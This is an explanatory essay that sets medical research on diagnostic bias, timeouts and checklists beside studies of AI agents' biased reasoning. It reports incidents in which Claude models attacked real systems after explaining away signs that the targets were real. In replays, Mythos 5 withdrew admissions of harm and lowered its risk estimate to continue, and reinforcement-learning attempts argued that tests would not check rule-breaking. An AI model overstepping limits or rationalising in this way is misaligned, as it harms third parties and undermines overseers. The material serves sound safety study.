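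Rising confidence could even do harm, because students who trust their reasoning more without reasoning any better may stop looking sooner. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede list overconfidence as one of the most powerful obstacles to correcting bias.

### Teaching what tells two diseases apart

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, taught doctors about diseases instead of biases. They recruited 91 second-year residents from eight teaching hospitals in Brazil and randomly assigned each to study one of two sets of similar-looking diseases. One set causes chronic diarrhoea and the other causes jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes.

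The teaching took two hours. For each written case, the residents gave a diagnosis and then filled in a table comparing it with the alternatives. They listed the findings that supported each diagnosis, those that counted against it, and the expected findings that were missing. They rated how likely each diagnosis was, separated findings shared by several diseases from those that pointed to only one, and listed the findings that best told the diseases apart. They then compared their tables with versions four experts had agreed on and marked the distinguishing findings they had missed.

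A week later, the residents took part in what they thought were two unrelated studies. In the first, they read several cases with a diagnosis attached and rated how likely it was to be correct. One of these, the biasing case, was either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. It was meant to bring that diagnosis to mind in the second study, where the residents diagnosed new cases. Three of the new cases resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all six had some other cause. Experts scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 1.

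Mamede and colleagues call residents "immunised" if they had studied the diseases that resembled their biasing case. But every resident had studied one of the two sets of diseases, so the "non-immunised" residents had studied the diseases in their other three cases. The results are easier to understand when grouped by what the residents had studied.

| Average accuracy score | Had studied these diseases | Had not studied them |
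|---|---|---|
| Cases resembling the biasing case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Other cases | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Studying the diseases improved residents' accuracy on cases that resembled the biasing case (p = 0.004). It also halved how often they wrongly gave the biasing diagnosis in those cases, from an average of 0.60 times in three cases to 0.30. On the other cases, the gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

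Mamede and colleagues' conclusion that the teaching counteracted the bias may be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for their main result. If the teaching protected against bias in particular, it should have helped more on the cases resembling the biasing case than on the others. The gains were 0.16 and 0.05, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.17, from the published comparison of the two groups' overall scores, which amounts to a test of this difference). The experiment is good evidence that studying a set of diseases helps doctors with misleading cases of those diseases, but it does not establish that the teaching did more than make them better at diagnosing those diseases in general.

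One strength of the design is that every resident did the same exercise, on one set of diseases or the other. If the exercise had only made them more careful, it should have helped equally with both sets.

The residents still scored only 0.40 after the teaching, on cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The test came only one week after the teaching, so the benefit may not last, and Mamede and colleagues expect that doctors would need repeated sessions. Written cases also give the doctor all the evidence, but a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to look for. The method used to induce bias is not fully reliable either. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with different cases, failed to reproduce the availability bias that Mamede's group had induced in an earlier study.

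*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, a later experiment with 62 residents in the Netherlands, offers more direct support for the role of knowledge. After a biasing phase and a set of test cases, the residents had at most two seconds to decide whether each of 24 findings was associated with a disease. Those who knew the distinguishing findings better had given the biased diagnosis an average of 0.35 times in four cases, compared with 0.97 for the others. However, the residents were not assigned to different levels of knowledge, so those who knew more may also have differed in other ways, such as general ability.

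### Why knowing the findings could protect a doctor

Likelihood ratios help explain why this kind of knowledge might work where a warning about bias does not. Suppose a doctor who has just seen a case of hepatitis favours it over another disease by 4 to 1 in the next patient. Jaundice is equally common in both diseases, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A second finding occurs in 5% of patients with hepatitis and 50% of patients with the other disease, so it should divide the odds of hepatitis by ten and lower its probability from 80% to 29%.

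A doctor who does not know what the second finding means will treat it like the jaundice and stay at 80%. Knowing about availability bias might prompt this doctor to reread the case, but the doctor still won't know what the finding means. The doctor could lower the estimate as a precaution, but would have to guess by how much. Lowering it would also be a mistake whenever the first diagnosis was right.

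A doctor who knows the finding also doesn't need to notice the bias. The doctor sees that the finding does not fit hepatitis and so has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, even without suspecting that the previous patient influenced it. Mamede and colleagues argue that doctors who know such findings well are less likely to overlook them when something irrelevant brings another disease to mind.

This protection is limited to the diseases taught. Learning to distinguish causes of jaundice doesn't help a doctor diagnose chest pain, so teachers would have to cover one group of diseases after another. A general skill of catching one's own biases would be far more useful, but no one has shown how to teach it.

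### When the knowledge is already there

Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems, yet separate copies of the model identified most of the same tool results as signs of a real system. Missing knowledge therefore does not explain the attacks, and more lessons about security certificates would probably not have helped.

Models can also recognise biased reasoning without avoiding it. Anthropic showed newer models the transcripts of the incidents and asked whether the reasoning in them was biased. Claude Opus 5 said yes almost every time. But when Anthropic had it take over at a key decision in the internal research model's transcript, it almost always went ahead. Continuing another model's work for one step is an artificial test, but the result resembles the gap between residents' ability to name a bias and their ability to avoid it.

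Anthropic has since tried to measure this problem and find its source in training. It built 12 simulated scenarios that had drawn biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other models, such as a hacking exercise in which the agent might publish malicious software. It ran each scenario five times per model, and another AI model scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The scoring model gave bad scores to reasoning that explained away signs of a real target or redefined a rule, for example by claiming that publishing a package "isn't really 'attacking' the registry".

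| Model | Average score (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Earlier models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.5–5.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 |

The newest models did best, although Mythos 5 scored worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. The test may overstate the newest models' improvement. Anthropic chose scenarios that existing models were known to get wrong, so a new model with different weaknesses would score better on them even if it were no less biased overall.

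### Searching for a cause

Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning. It examined attempts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of these attempts. In the largest group for Mythos 5, about 42% of the flagged cases, the model's reasoning included both an acknowledgment that it was breaking an instruction and an argument that the tests would not check.

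If training had rewarded such arguments, they should have become more common during training, but they became less common in Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and stayed about level in the other models. This is somewhat reassuring, but a behaviour can survive training without increasing, and a classifier that reads written reasoning will miss excuses the model does not write down.

A pattern closer to the incident appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training attempts, in which the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was simulated. Many of these attempts involved faulty tasks with no legitimate solution. The model was right that the websites were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that training so often in artificial settings may lead models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. That would be a reasonable first guess in training but dangerous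 outside it. Anthropic has not shown that this assumption caused the attack.

The evidence for a remedy is stronger than the evidence for any cause. Anthropic has built training tasks, which it calls alignment environments, that teach a model to respect limits. In one type, developers make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

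To test these tasks, Anthropic started from a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning, which scored about 5.2 on average. Training it further with more alignment environments lowered the score to about 2.8. The final Mythos 5, trained from the same saved version without the extra environments, scored about 4.1. Medicine has no equivalent of this comparison because a partly trained doctor can't be copied and trained in two different ways.

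But the extra environments may not be the only difference between the two versions. When Anthropic removed early versions of the alignment environments from Mythos 5's training, it also added a penalty for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic chose this version for release because its staff found the model more usable, and it suspected that the environments made the model lazy. It now considers removing them a mistake.

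### Rewarding confidence that builds gradually

A more direct approach is to change how quickly a model settles on an answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) first measures this by cutting off a model's written reasoning at different points and making it answer immediately. If its early answers match its final one, the reasoning in between probably did little to decide the answer. On a set of common-sense questions, such reasoning contained 2.8 times as many logical flaws as reasoning where confidence built up gradually, but on three harder sets it contained only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many.

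Their training method turns this measurement into a reward:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each gets a basic score according to whether its answer is better or worse than the average for the group.
2. The software cuts each attempt off at six points, from the very start to the very end, and has the model answer ten times at each point.
3. It records the share of answers that are correct at each point, and multiplies the six shares by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5.
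4. It adds up the results, multiplies the total by a chosen strength, and subtracts that from the basic score.
5. Training then makes attempts with high scores more likely and those with low scores less likely.

Some invented attempts show the effect, with the strength set to 1.

| Attempt | Share of correct answers at the six points | Change to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Works towards the right answer | 0%, 10%, 30%, 60%, 90%, 100% | +0.77 |
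| Has the right answer almost from the start | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 100% | +0.05 |
| Starts right and talks itself out of it | 90%, 90%, 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% | −0.72 |
| Settles on a wrong answer at once and keeps it | 0% throughout | 0 |

The last line shows a weakness. During training, the method compares early answers with the correct answer, not with the model's own final answer, so it gives no extra penalty to an attempt that settles immediately on a wrong answer, which is the most harmful kind of premature closure. It also gives almost no bonus for having the right answer early, although good early ideas helped Elstein's physicians.

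The method still improved accuracy. On a hard version of a number puzzle, a small model solved 61% of problems on the first try, compared with 19% after ordinary training. Some of this gain came from rewarding wrong attempts that had contained the right answer partway through. When the researchers adjusted the scores of correct attempts only, accuracy still rose by 24 percentage points. Gains were smaller on other tests. Accuracy on science questions rose by three to six points. On a competition with 30 maths problems, the share solved at least once in 64 tries rose from 37% to 43%, a difference of two problems.

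Gai and colleagues also gave models maths questions with misleading hints, which are closer to the false frames that agents meet. After the new training, a model mentioned the hint in 22% of answers on one set, up from 15%, and in 8% on another, up from 5%. Mentioning a hint makes the reasoning easier to check, but a model can mention a hint and still follow it. All the models in the training experiments were small, and none had to gather evidence over a long task.

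### Cutting off runs that have gone astray

Training that rewards only the final result may also discourage agents from gathering evidence. If an agent asks two excellent questions, misunderstands an answer, and then spends 20 turns making no progress, it may learn to avoid the questions as well as the mistakes that followed.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, call the point of no return a belief trap. Once in it, the agent on average gets no closer to the truth. They show that, under certain assumptions, a good early step gets negative credit on average if

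d > Δ / L

where Δ is the number of turns from that step to the trap, L is the number of turns spent in the trap, and d measures how quickly the agent's estimated prospects get worse there. For a step three turns before the trap, six wasted turns give a threshold of 0.5, while 30 wasted turns lower it to 0.1. The longer the agent flounders, the more easily training learns the wrong lesson.

Their method, T3, cuts off a training run when the agent shows signs that it has stopped making progress, and trains only on what came before. The sign depends on the task. When the agent has to guess a hidden number, the sign is a guess that contradicts earlier feedback. When it has to identify a hidden circuit, the sign is three turns in a row that rule nothing out. In a story puzzle with yes-or-no questions, the sign is five replies of "unknown" in a row.

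The researchers added T3 to three standard training algorithms and tested it on five tasks. It raised 17 of 18 scores, three of them by less than a point. On the circuit task, one algorithm's success rate rose from 62% to 78%. Part of the benefit may come from shorter runs, because a 10% chance of stopping at each step, regardless of progress, raised the rate to 69%. But stopping too early also cuts off useful steps, and a 50% chance of stopping at each step lowered the rate to 13%.

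T3 suits puzzles where software can tell whether the agent is narrowing down the answer. Two of the five tasks used the correct answer to decide when to stop. Long real-world tasks seldom provide such a signal, and an agent with a false belief may not look stuck. Mythos 5 was making excellent progress by the standards of its exercise during its attack, so a rule for stopping stalled runs would probably have let it continue.

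### How far does the comparison with teaching go?

The main weakness of bias training for doctors is that a doctor has to remember the lesson, notice that it applies and choose to act on it. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it can make a model more likely to stop at an obstacle even if the model never identifies its own reasoning as biased. Every copy of the model then has the same tendency, and developers can measure it again before release.

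Whether training transfers to new situations matters as much for models as for doctors. Anthropic's result is encouraging because its alignment environments improved scores on an evaluation it had not used for training. But these environments reward a model for respecting limits, and many of the evaluation scenarios also involve limits. Nobody has shown that the same training would help an agent that misreads a bug report or pursues the wrong cause of a plane crash, where no rule requires it to stop.

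Subject knowledge still matters for these tasks, because an agent that does not know how two faults differ cannot tell them apart, however willing it is to change its mind. Mamede's approach of practising on similar-looking cases, with feedback on the evidence that distinguishes them, could also make sense for models that lack this knowledge, although neither Gai's method nor T3 tests it.

Because training changes a model's behaviour directly, mistakes in the training do too, whereas a doctor can ignore a bad lecture. A model that loses reward for unnecessary questions may also learn to ask fewer necessary ones, which could keep it from settling on an answer too early.

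## Do diagnostic timeouts and checklists help?

Trials have not shown that pausing to reconsider a diagnosis makes doctors more accurate. Lists of possible diagnoses look more useful, though in the most informative experiment they helped only when the right diagnosis was on the list. Anthropic's tests on Claude models fit this pattern. A specific statement just before a decision had a large effect, while a neutral interruption had little.

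### What a clinician does in a timeout

A diagnostic timeout is a planned pause in which a clinician reconsiders the working diagnosis. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (2026) suggests pausing at admission, before an invasive procedure, at handover, at discharge from intensive care, and when a patient unexpectedly gets worse or does not respond to treatment. The clinician then asks whether the diagnosis still explains the course of the illness, whether any new evidence contradicts it, and whether a dangerous alternative needs to be ruled out now.

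Suppose a young adult has taken asthma medicine for a month and is still short of breath. A busy doctor might just add a second drug. In a timeout, the doctor would instead:

1. stop and state the working diagnosis, asthma;
2. look for anything asthma does not explain well, such as breathlessness that gets worse when the patient lies down;
3. consider dangerous alternatives, such as a tumour pressing on the windpipe;
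4. order a test that could tell them apart, such as a chest scan, or keep the diagnosis and decide what would change it.

Knowing when to pause may be harder than pausing, because a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early sees no reason to reconsider it. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* (2026) therefore recommends tying timeouts to events, such as a treatment that fails, and not to elapsed time alone. According to *Learners’ perceptions of the medical pause* (2026), novices may not be able to judge when to pause, and a team leader or a computer system could help them decide.

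*The medical pause* (2021) warns that pausing can interrupt a team that is working well, and that some emergencies, such as an urgent caesarean, leave no time for it. But the review also cites evidence that a ten-second pause can be enough for a trained emergency team.

A timeout gives the doctor more time, a general reminder to be careful and, in some versions, specific things to check. Researchers have tested these separately, and extra time and general reminders seem to do little unless the doctor also has specific things to check.

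### More time and more care

*The etiology of diagnostic errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) compared quick and careful diagnosis among Canadian residents who had just taken a national licensing exam. The 96 residents tested in 2010 were told to diagnose 20 cases on a computer as quickly as possible without making mistakes. Another 108, tested in 2011, were told to be careful, thorough and reflective with the same cases. The careful group spent 89 seconds on each case and the quick group 69, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 45.0% and 44.5%.

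The groups came from different years and weren't randomly assigned, so a difference in ability could have hidden a small benefit. Twenty extra seconds is also not much time. But in both groups, wrong answers took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones, probably because hard cases take longer and produce more mistakes. If haste were the main cause of error, though, wrong answers should have tended to come faster.

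A resident working from a written case can use extra time only to review the same evidence, whereas a doctor with a real patient can repeat the examination or order a scan. The experiment is evidence against thinking for longer as a remedy, but it provides little evidence on whether gathering more information would help.

A second look by itself does not help much either. In an experiment at McMaster University's teaching hospitals, 47 residents diagnosed 16 written cases quickly and could then reconsider every answer. They spent an average of 97 seconds on each case the first time and 17 seconds the second time. They changed 60 of 745 diagnoses, which raised the number of fully correct ones from 309 to 322.

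The answers the residents changed had been worse than average and got better, so the residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong. But they changed only 28 of the 158 completely wrong answers. Half the residents could reread the whole case, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph. Those with the whole case changed more answers but were no more accurate. This fits the view that missing knowledge causes many errors.

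O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a more structured reminder, the mnemonic SLOW, which prompts doctors to ask whether they are sure, what is lacking, what the opposite conclusion would be and what the worst case is. They randomly assigned medical students and doctors to work through ten online cases with or without SLOW. Each case was meant to trigger a particular bias, and participants using SLOW had to complete a checklist after each case.

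The SLOW group averaged 2.8 correct cases and the control group 3.1. About three-quarters of the people who started the experiment dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving fewer than half the number the researchers had planned for. Even so, the gain they had hoped for, about ten percentage points or one case in ten, is unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more.

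The tool did not significantly slow people down either, and O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some participants clicked through the checklist without engaging with it. Yet doctors and students who tried SLOW in separate interviews liked it, and the researchers judged that it improved the users' thinking and made their plans safer. This contrast is a reason to be wary of studies that only ask users whether a tool helped.

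### Timeouts with real patients

Most studies of timeouts on real wards do only that, or count how often staff changed their plans. In *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025), nurses could call timeouts on a 48-bed children's ward. This is a sensible way to deal with overconfident doctors, because the person who calls the timeout need not be the one who made the diagnosis. Nurses called 13 timeouts in six months, of which nearly half led to further investigation and two led to more intensive care. Staff reported better communication and teamwork, but the study did not measure whether the children's diagnoses became more accurate.

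Some further investigation will be unnecessary, and a changed diagnosis is not always a better one. In one emergency department, physicians used general and symptom-specific checklists for two months and changed their working diagnosis in about 10% of cases. They thought the checklists had helped them avoid errors, but the study did not measure whether they had.

Staff may take a timeout without doing what it is meant to prompt. At one hospital, teams took timeouts for children admitted with abdominal pain, partly to get doctors to write down a fuller list of possible diagnoses. The share of residents' notes with a complete list fell from 67% to 58%, and the quality of the lists barely changed.

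Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Reboot*, tried to measure how a timeout affects the diagnosis. They gave senior residents in an American hospital a pocket card to work through when a patient still had no clear diagnosis after 24 hours. Residents identified 25 such patients in the three months before they had the card, but used the card for only seven in the three months after. Each use took about 20 minutes, and lack of time was a major reason they didn't use it more.

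Six of the seven patients got a new leading diagnosis, compared with 13 of the 25 earlier patients. After adjustment for age and sex, the difference was small and far from statistically significant. The measure also counted some refinements of the old diagnoses as new ones. For example, "pneumonia" became "aspiration pneumonia" and "acute encephalopathy" became "multifactorial encephalopathy", and neither change suggests that a doctor had corrected a wrong diagnosis.

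In *Checklists to prevent diagnostic errors*, Ely and Graber (2015) came closer to answering the question with a randomised trial of a timeout combined with a checklist in an emergency department and an urgent care clinic. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Diagnostic time out*, physicians were to pause for two minutes after taking the history and examining the patient, and review a list of possible causes of the complaint. The researchers had lists for 60 common complaints, such as chest pain.

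The checklist did not significantly reduce diagnostic errors, but the trial included only 14 physicians and 100 patients. If each group had 50 patients and physicians normally misdiagnosed 16% of them, a checklist that halved the error rate would reduce errors from eight to four. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small, so the trial could have missed even a large benefit.

The evidence has not improved much since. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, published in October 2026, calls pauses promising but notes that no controlled trial has yet shown that they improve diagnosis. Khan and colleagues point out that most research on how clinicians think still takes place in experiments or simulations.

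### Lists that name the possibilities

In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (2011), Ely, Graber and Croskerry take the idea of diagnostic checklists from professions such as aviation and nuclear power, which have used checklists to reduce errors. They distinguish general checklists, which apply to any patient, from checklists for a particular complaint or disease. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* quotes some of the steps for general use, including "Obtain your own complete medical history" and "pause to reflect".

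A pilot who reads "flaps" on a checklist can check whether the flaps are set. The instruction "pause to reflect" gives a doctor nothing specific to check, so the doctor can tick the box without changing anything. A list of the causes of breathlessness is closer to the pilot's checklist, because the doctor can check each cause against the patient.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues (2013) that compared general and specific checklists. The general checklist, based on the one by Ely and colleagues, included a diagnostic timeout. The specific checklist suggested diagnoses for the case at hand. In the experiment, 188 medical students named the three most likely diagnoses for each of five cases, first by intuition, then with one kind of checklist, and then with the other.

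Specific lists made the students more accurate on difficult cases, but the general list did not improve their accuracy substantially. This suggests that the diagnoses named in the specific lists made the difference. Every student answered the same case three times, so a second look could explain some of the gain, but the general list gave them a second look too.

Other results are less consistent. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (2015) summarises several studies in which Sibbald and colleagues found that clinicians made fewer errors when they used a checklist to verify their reading of an electrocardiogram or their examination of a heart. In a later trial on reading electrocardiograms, neither a specific checklist nor a debiasing checklist significantly improved performance compared with no checklist. AHRQ notes that checklists seem to help more with complex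 cases, although the evidence is not conclusive and doctors often cannot tell in advance which cases are complex.

The weakness of a specific list is that the patient may have something not on it. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues tested this in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021) with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. The students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing freely from 30 tests such as chest X-rays and blood tests.

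A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group got a general prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The rest got the same prompt and a list of 17 possible causes, which included the right diagnosis for three of the six patients. The researchers warned them that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

| Average result | No help | General prompt | List with the right diagnosis | List without it |
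|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Right diagnosis among those written down | not asked | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Time per case | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 28 s | 3 min 52 s | 4 min 20 s |

Only the list with the right diagnosis made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. The general prompt had little effect, which agrees with the results for SLOW and for the general list in Shimizu's experiment. Students with only the prompt wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but gave it as their answer in 53%, so in roughly one case in six they considered the right diagnosis but chose another.

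Kämmer and colleagues worry that incomplete lists could do harm, since no practical list can include every disease. By their own averages, however, a list doesn't need to be close to complete. Accuracy was 75% when the list included the right diagnosis and 43% when it didn't. A list that includes the right diagnosis in 31% of cases would therefore have an expected accuracy of 0.31 × 75% + 0.69 × 43%, or about 53%, the same as with the general prompt. A list of 17 common causes of breathlessness should include the right diagnosis much more often than that.

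This calculation treats all patients alike. The diseases missing from a list will mostly be rare ones, which doctors are already more likely to overlook. The lists also raised students' confidence by about ten points whether or not they contained the right diagnosis. Students with an incomplete list were more confident than students with no help, but no more likely to be right. On a ward, this confidence could lead a doctor to stop looking, although the lists did not change how many tests the students ordered.

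### Reminding an agent of its limits

Mehta and Datta's general instruction to commit to a strategy changed how the agent worked without noticeably changing how often it was right. Anthropic tested more specific messages by replaying parts of the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems.

In one experiment, Anthropic replayed the Claude Mythos 5 transcript from points close to harmful actions. The researchers inserted a user message that began "Only the hosts, services, and accounts explicitly named in your task are in scope" and told the model not to touch any other system. They varied the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and action by the model) between this message and the start of the replay.

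| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next step | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic attributes the decline to momentum, the model's tendency to continue a course of action because it is already on it. The researchers saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Claude Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. All the percentages are multiples of five, so each condition may have had as few as 20 replays. If so, the fall from 55% to 40% amounts to three replays and could be due to chance, but the difference between 90% and 40% would still be hard to explain by chance.

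The content of the later turns, rather than the passage of time, may have weakened the reminder. Those turns presumably came from the original run, in which the model had no reminder and was working on systems outside its task. With the message inserted three turns back, the context would show an agent that had received a clear rule and carried on anyway, and the model might continue that pattern. In a live run, most copies would have stopped as soon as the message arrived, so the experiment does not show how quickly an agent forgets a reminder it has begun to obey.

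"Reminder" is also slightly misleading, because the original prompts had not limited where the agent could look. The message gave Mythos 5 a new rule as well as a reason to pause, which makes it more like a specific checklist than a timeout. The rule was also easy to apply, because it only required checking whether the task named a system. Signs that a target was real had barely changed what Mythos 5 did, since it could explain them away.

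A check should come immediately before an action that could do harm, such as publishing software or using someone else's password. Software can insert a sentence at that point in almost no time, whereas Walayat's residents needed 20 minutes. But the software would first have to recognise the dangerous action. Anthropic tested the message only near harmful actions, so the 90% figure does not show how often the message would halt legitimate work or whether an agent would start to ignore it after seeing it hundreds of times.

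### One sentence in a model's reasoning

A second experiment more cleanly separated the effect of an interruption from the effect of its content. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, began its reasoning with a sentence the researchers had written, and let it continue.

| Sentence inserted in the model's reasoning | Replays in which the model backed off |
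|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| A neutral sentence | 14% |
| A statement that the situation was real | 100% |
| A statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |

The neutral sentence is the closest equivalent in this test to a bare timeout. It may have helped a little, as the general prompt may have helped Kämmer's students, but most replays continued as before. The true statement worked every time. The false one eliminated the little caution the model had shown, but the model backed off only 5.5% of the time to begin with, so the test cannot show how much harm a false statement would do to a model that usually behaves well.

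The statements were stronger than items on a doctor's checklist. A student using a checklist still has to choose among 17 possibilities, while the inserted sentence gave the model the answer, in a place where the model would take it for its own conclusion. The experiment shows that the model would act on the right conclusion once it had reached it, but not that a pause would help it get there.

Somebody also has to know which statement is true. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access because it believed this, so any statement it had added during the original runs would probably have repeated the mistake. A rule to touch only the named systems does not require anyone to know whether the models have internet access.

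The internal model kept pursuing its goal even when it had good evidence. The researchers replayed the period in which it was deciding whether the internet was real, but showed it only unambiguous signs that it was. The model interpreted them correctly and never tried to attack those targets, but in every replay it then began looking for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic thinks this search could eventually have led it to mistake another real system for a simulated one.

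### Asking a model to think again

Anthropic also questioned the models without giving them new evidence, much as the McMaster residents got a second chance at the same cases. The researchers told the internal model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether this was biased. Every answer admitted some bias, and 60% admitted it fully, but only 28% went on to conclude that the internet was real.

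The model corrected errors more often than the residents did, but it had much more help. The question named the error and indicated its direction, whereas the residents had to find their own mistakes. Even with that help, in most answers the model acknowledged that the reasoning was biased but didn't change the conclusion.

Mythos 5 did worse. When it admitted that its actions might cause real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, without any new evidence to justify the change.

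Asking a model to reconsider can make it more certain of a wrong answer. A model that must explain why it is continuing can make its answer consistent by either stopping or lowering its estimate of the risk, and lowering the estimate lets it finish the task.

Getting a model to state the right principle did not help much either. The researchers asked the internal model whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not attack real targets, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that its targets were simulated or after narrowing its plan.

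These tests cover two models in the middle of hacking exercises, where admitting a mistake meant giving up the goal. A model might correct an arithmetic slip more readily, because doing so is less likely to mean giving up the goal. For agents searching the web, Li and colleagues found that restarting runs that had finished with low confidence was more useful than pausing for reflection midway through a run.

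Giving the internal model an acceptable way to stop worked better than questioning it. Anthropic told the model that if a fault made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. In replays from the point where its target shut down, the model always gave up within four turns. In replays from a later point, where it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option worked best before the model had found another way to pursue the task. A doctor in a timeout can write "cause unknown" and keep looking, but this model had no similar option until Anthropic added one.

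## Does considering the opposite help?

Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why a current conclusion may be wrong. It reduces several biases in psychology experiments, and a structured version makes doctors somewhat more accurate on average, although a trial with 186 medical students found no benefit. With agents, the wording of the question seems to matter a lot. Anthropic got poor answers when it asked one model why it was continuing an attack, and much better answers when it asked a different model whose permission it had.

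### A better instruction than "be fair"

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases to people's tendency not to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They say Francis Bacon was the first to notice this tendency.

Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people judged new evidence on social issues, and in the other, they tested a first impression of someone's personality. The researchers prompted people to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

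Telling people to be fair gives them nothing specific to do, and most of them probably think they are being fair already. Someone who believes a new colleague is shy may try to be fair and still ask only whether she likes quiet evenings at home. Considering the opposite would lead this person to ask a different question, such as whether she enjoys parties. Specific checklists have a similar advantage over general ones.

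### The price of an old Opel

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the technique on anchoring, which other remedies had failed to reduce. They cite work by Wilson and colleagues in which people were just as anchored when they could win a prize for the best estimate, or when they knew in advance that the anchor would distort their answer, and in which direction.

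A researcher took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent to 60 car mechanics and dealers, and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some of them that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and told the others 5,000. He also told half of each group that a friend thought the price was too low, if they had heard 2,800, or too high, if they had heard 5,000, and asked for arguments against the price. Then he asked all of them what the car was worth.

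| Average estimate, in marks | Heard 2,800 | Heard 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no counter-arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Gave counter-arguments first | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Giving counter-arguments reduced the gap by two-thirds. Mussweiler and colleagues attribute this to the facts a mechanic has in mind when he makes his own estimate. Considering whether the car is worth 5,000 marks makes him think of facts that fit that price, such as a sound engine. Asking him what argues against the price brings other facts to mind, such as the 160,000 kilometres the car has travelled.

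If this is right, people who think of more counter-arguments should move further from the anchor. Among the experts who heard 5,000 marks, those who gave more arguments tended to make lower estimates, but the relationship was just short of statistical significance. There was no clear relationship among those who heard 2,800 marks. That group gave only 1.3 arguments each on average, compared with 2.7 in the other group, perhaps because 2,800 marks seemed a reasonable price.

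The friend's opinion complicates the result, because a mechanic who hears that the customer would ask 5,000 marks and a friend thinks that is too much has some reason to lower his estimate, whatever facts come to mind. Mussweiler and colleagues worried about a different explanation, that mechanics had been too polite to contradict the customer until the friend's opinion made it easier. Their second experiment avoids both problems.

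In one study, 31 students estimated how likely Chancellor Helmut Kohl was to win the next German election, and how likely the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine was to become a candidate. They first compared each probability with an anchor of 20% or 80%, which they believed to be random. Some students then listed three arguments for each outcome, some listed three against, and some none. The arguments moved the estimates in the direction the students had argued, but the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates did not change significantly.

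This suggests that counter-arguments push the estimate away from the anchor without removing the anchor's own effect, so they help only if the anchor was misleading. Arguments that agree with the anchor push the estimate even further towards it.

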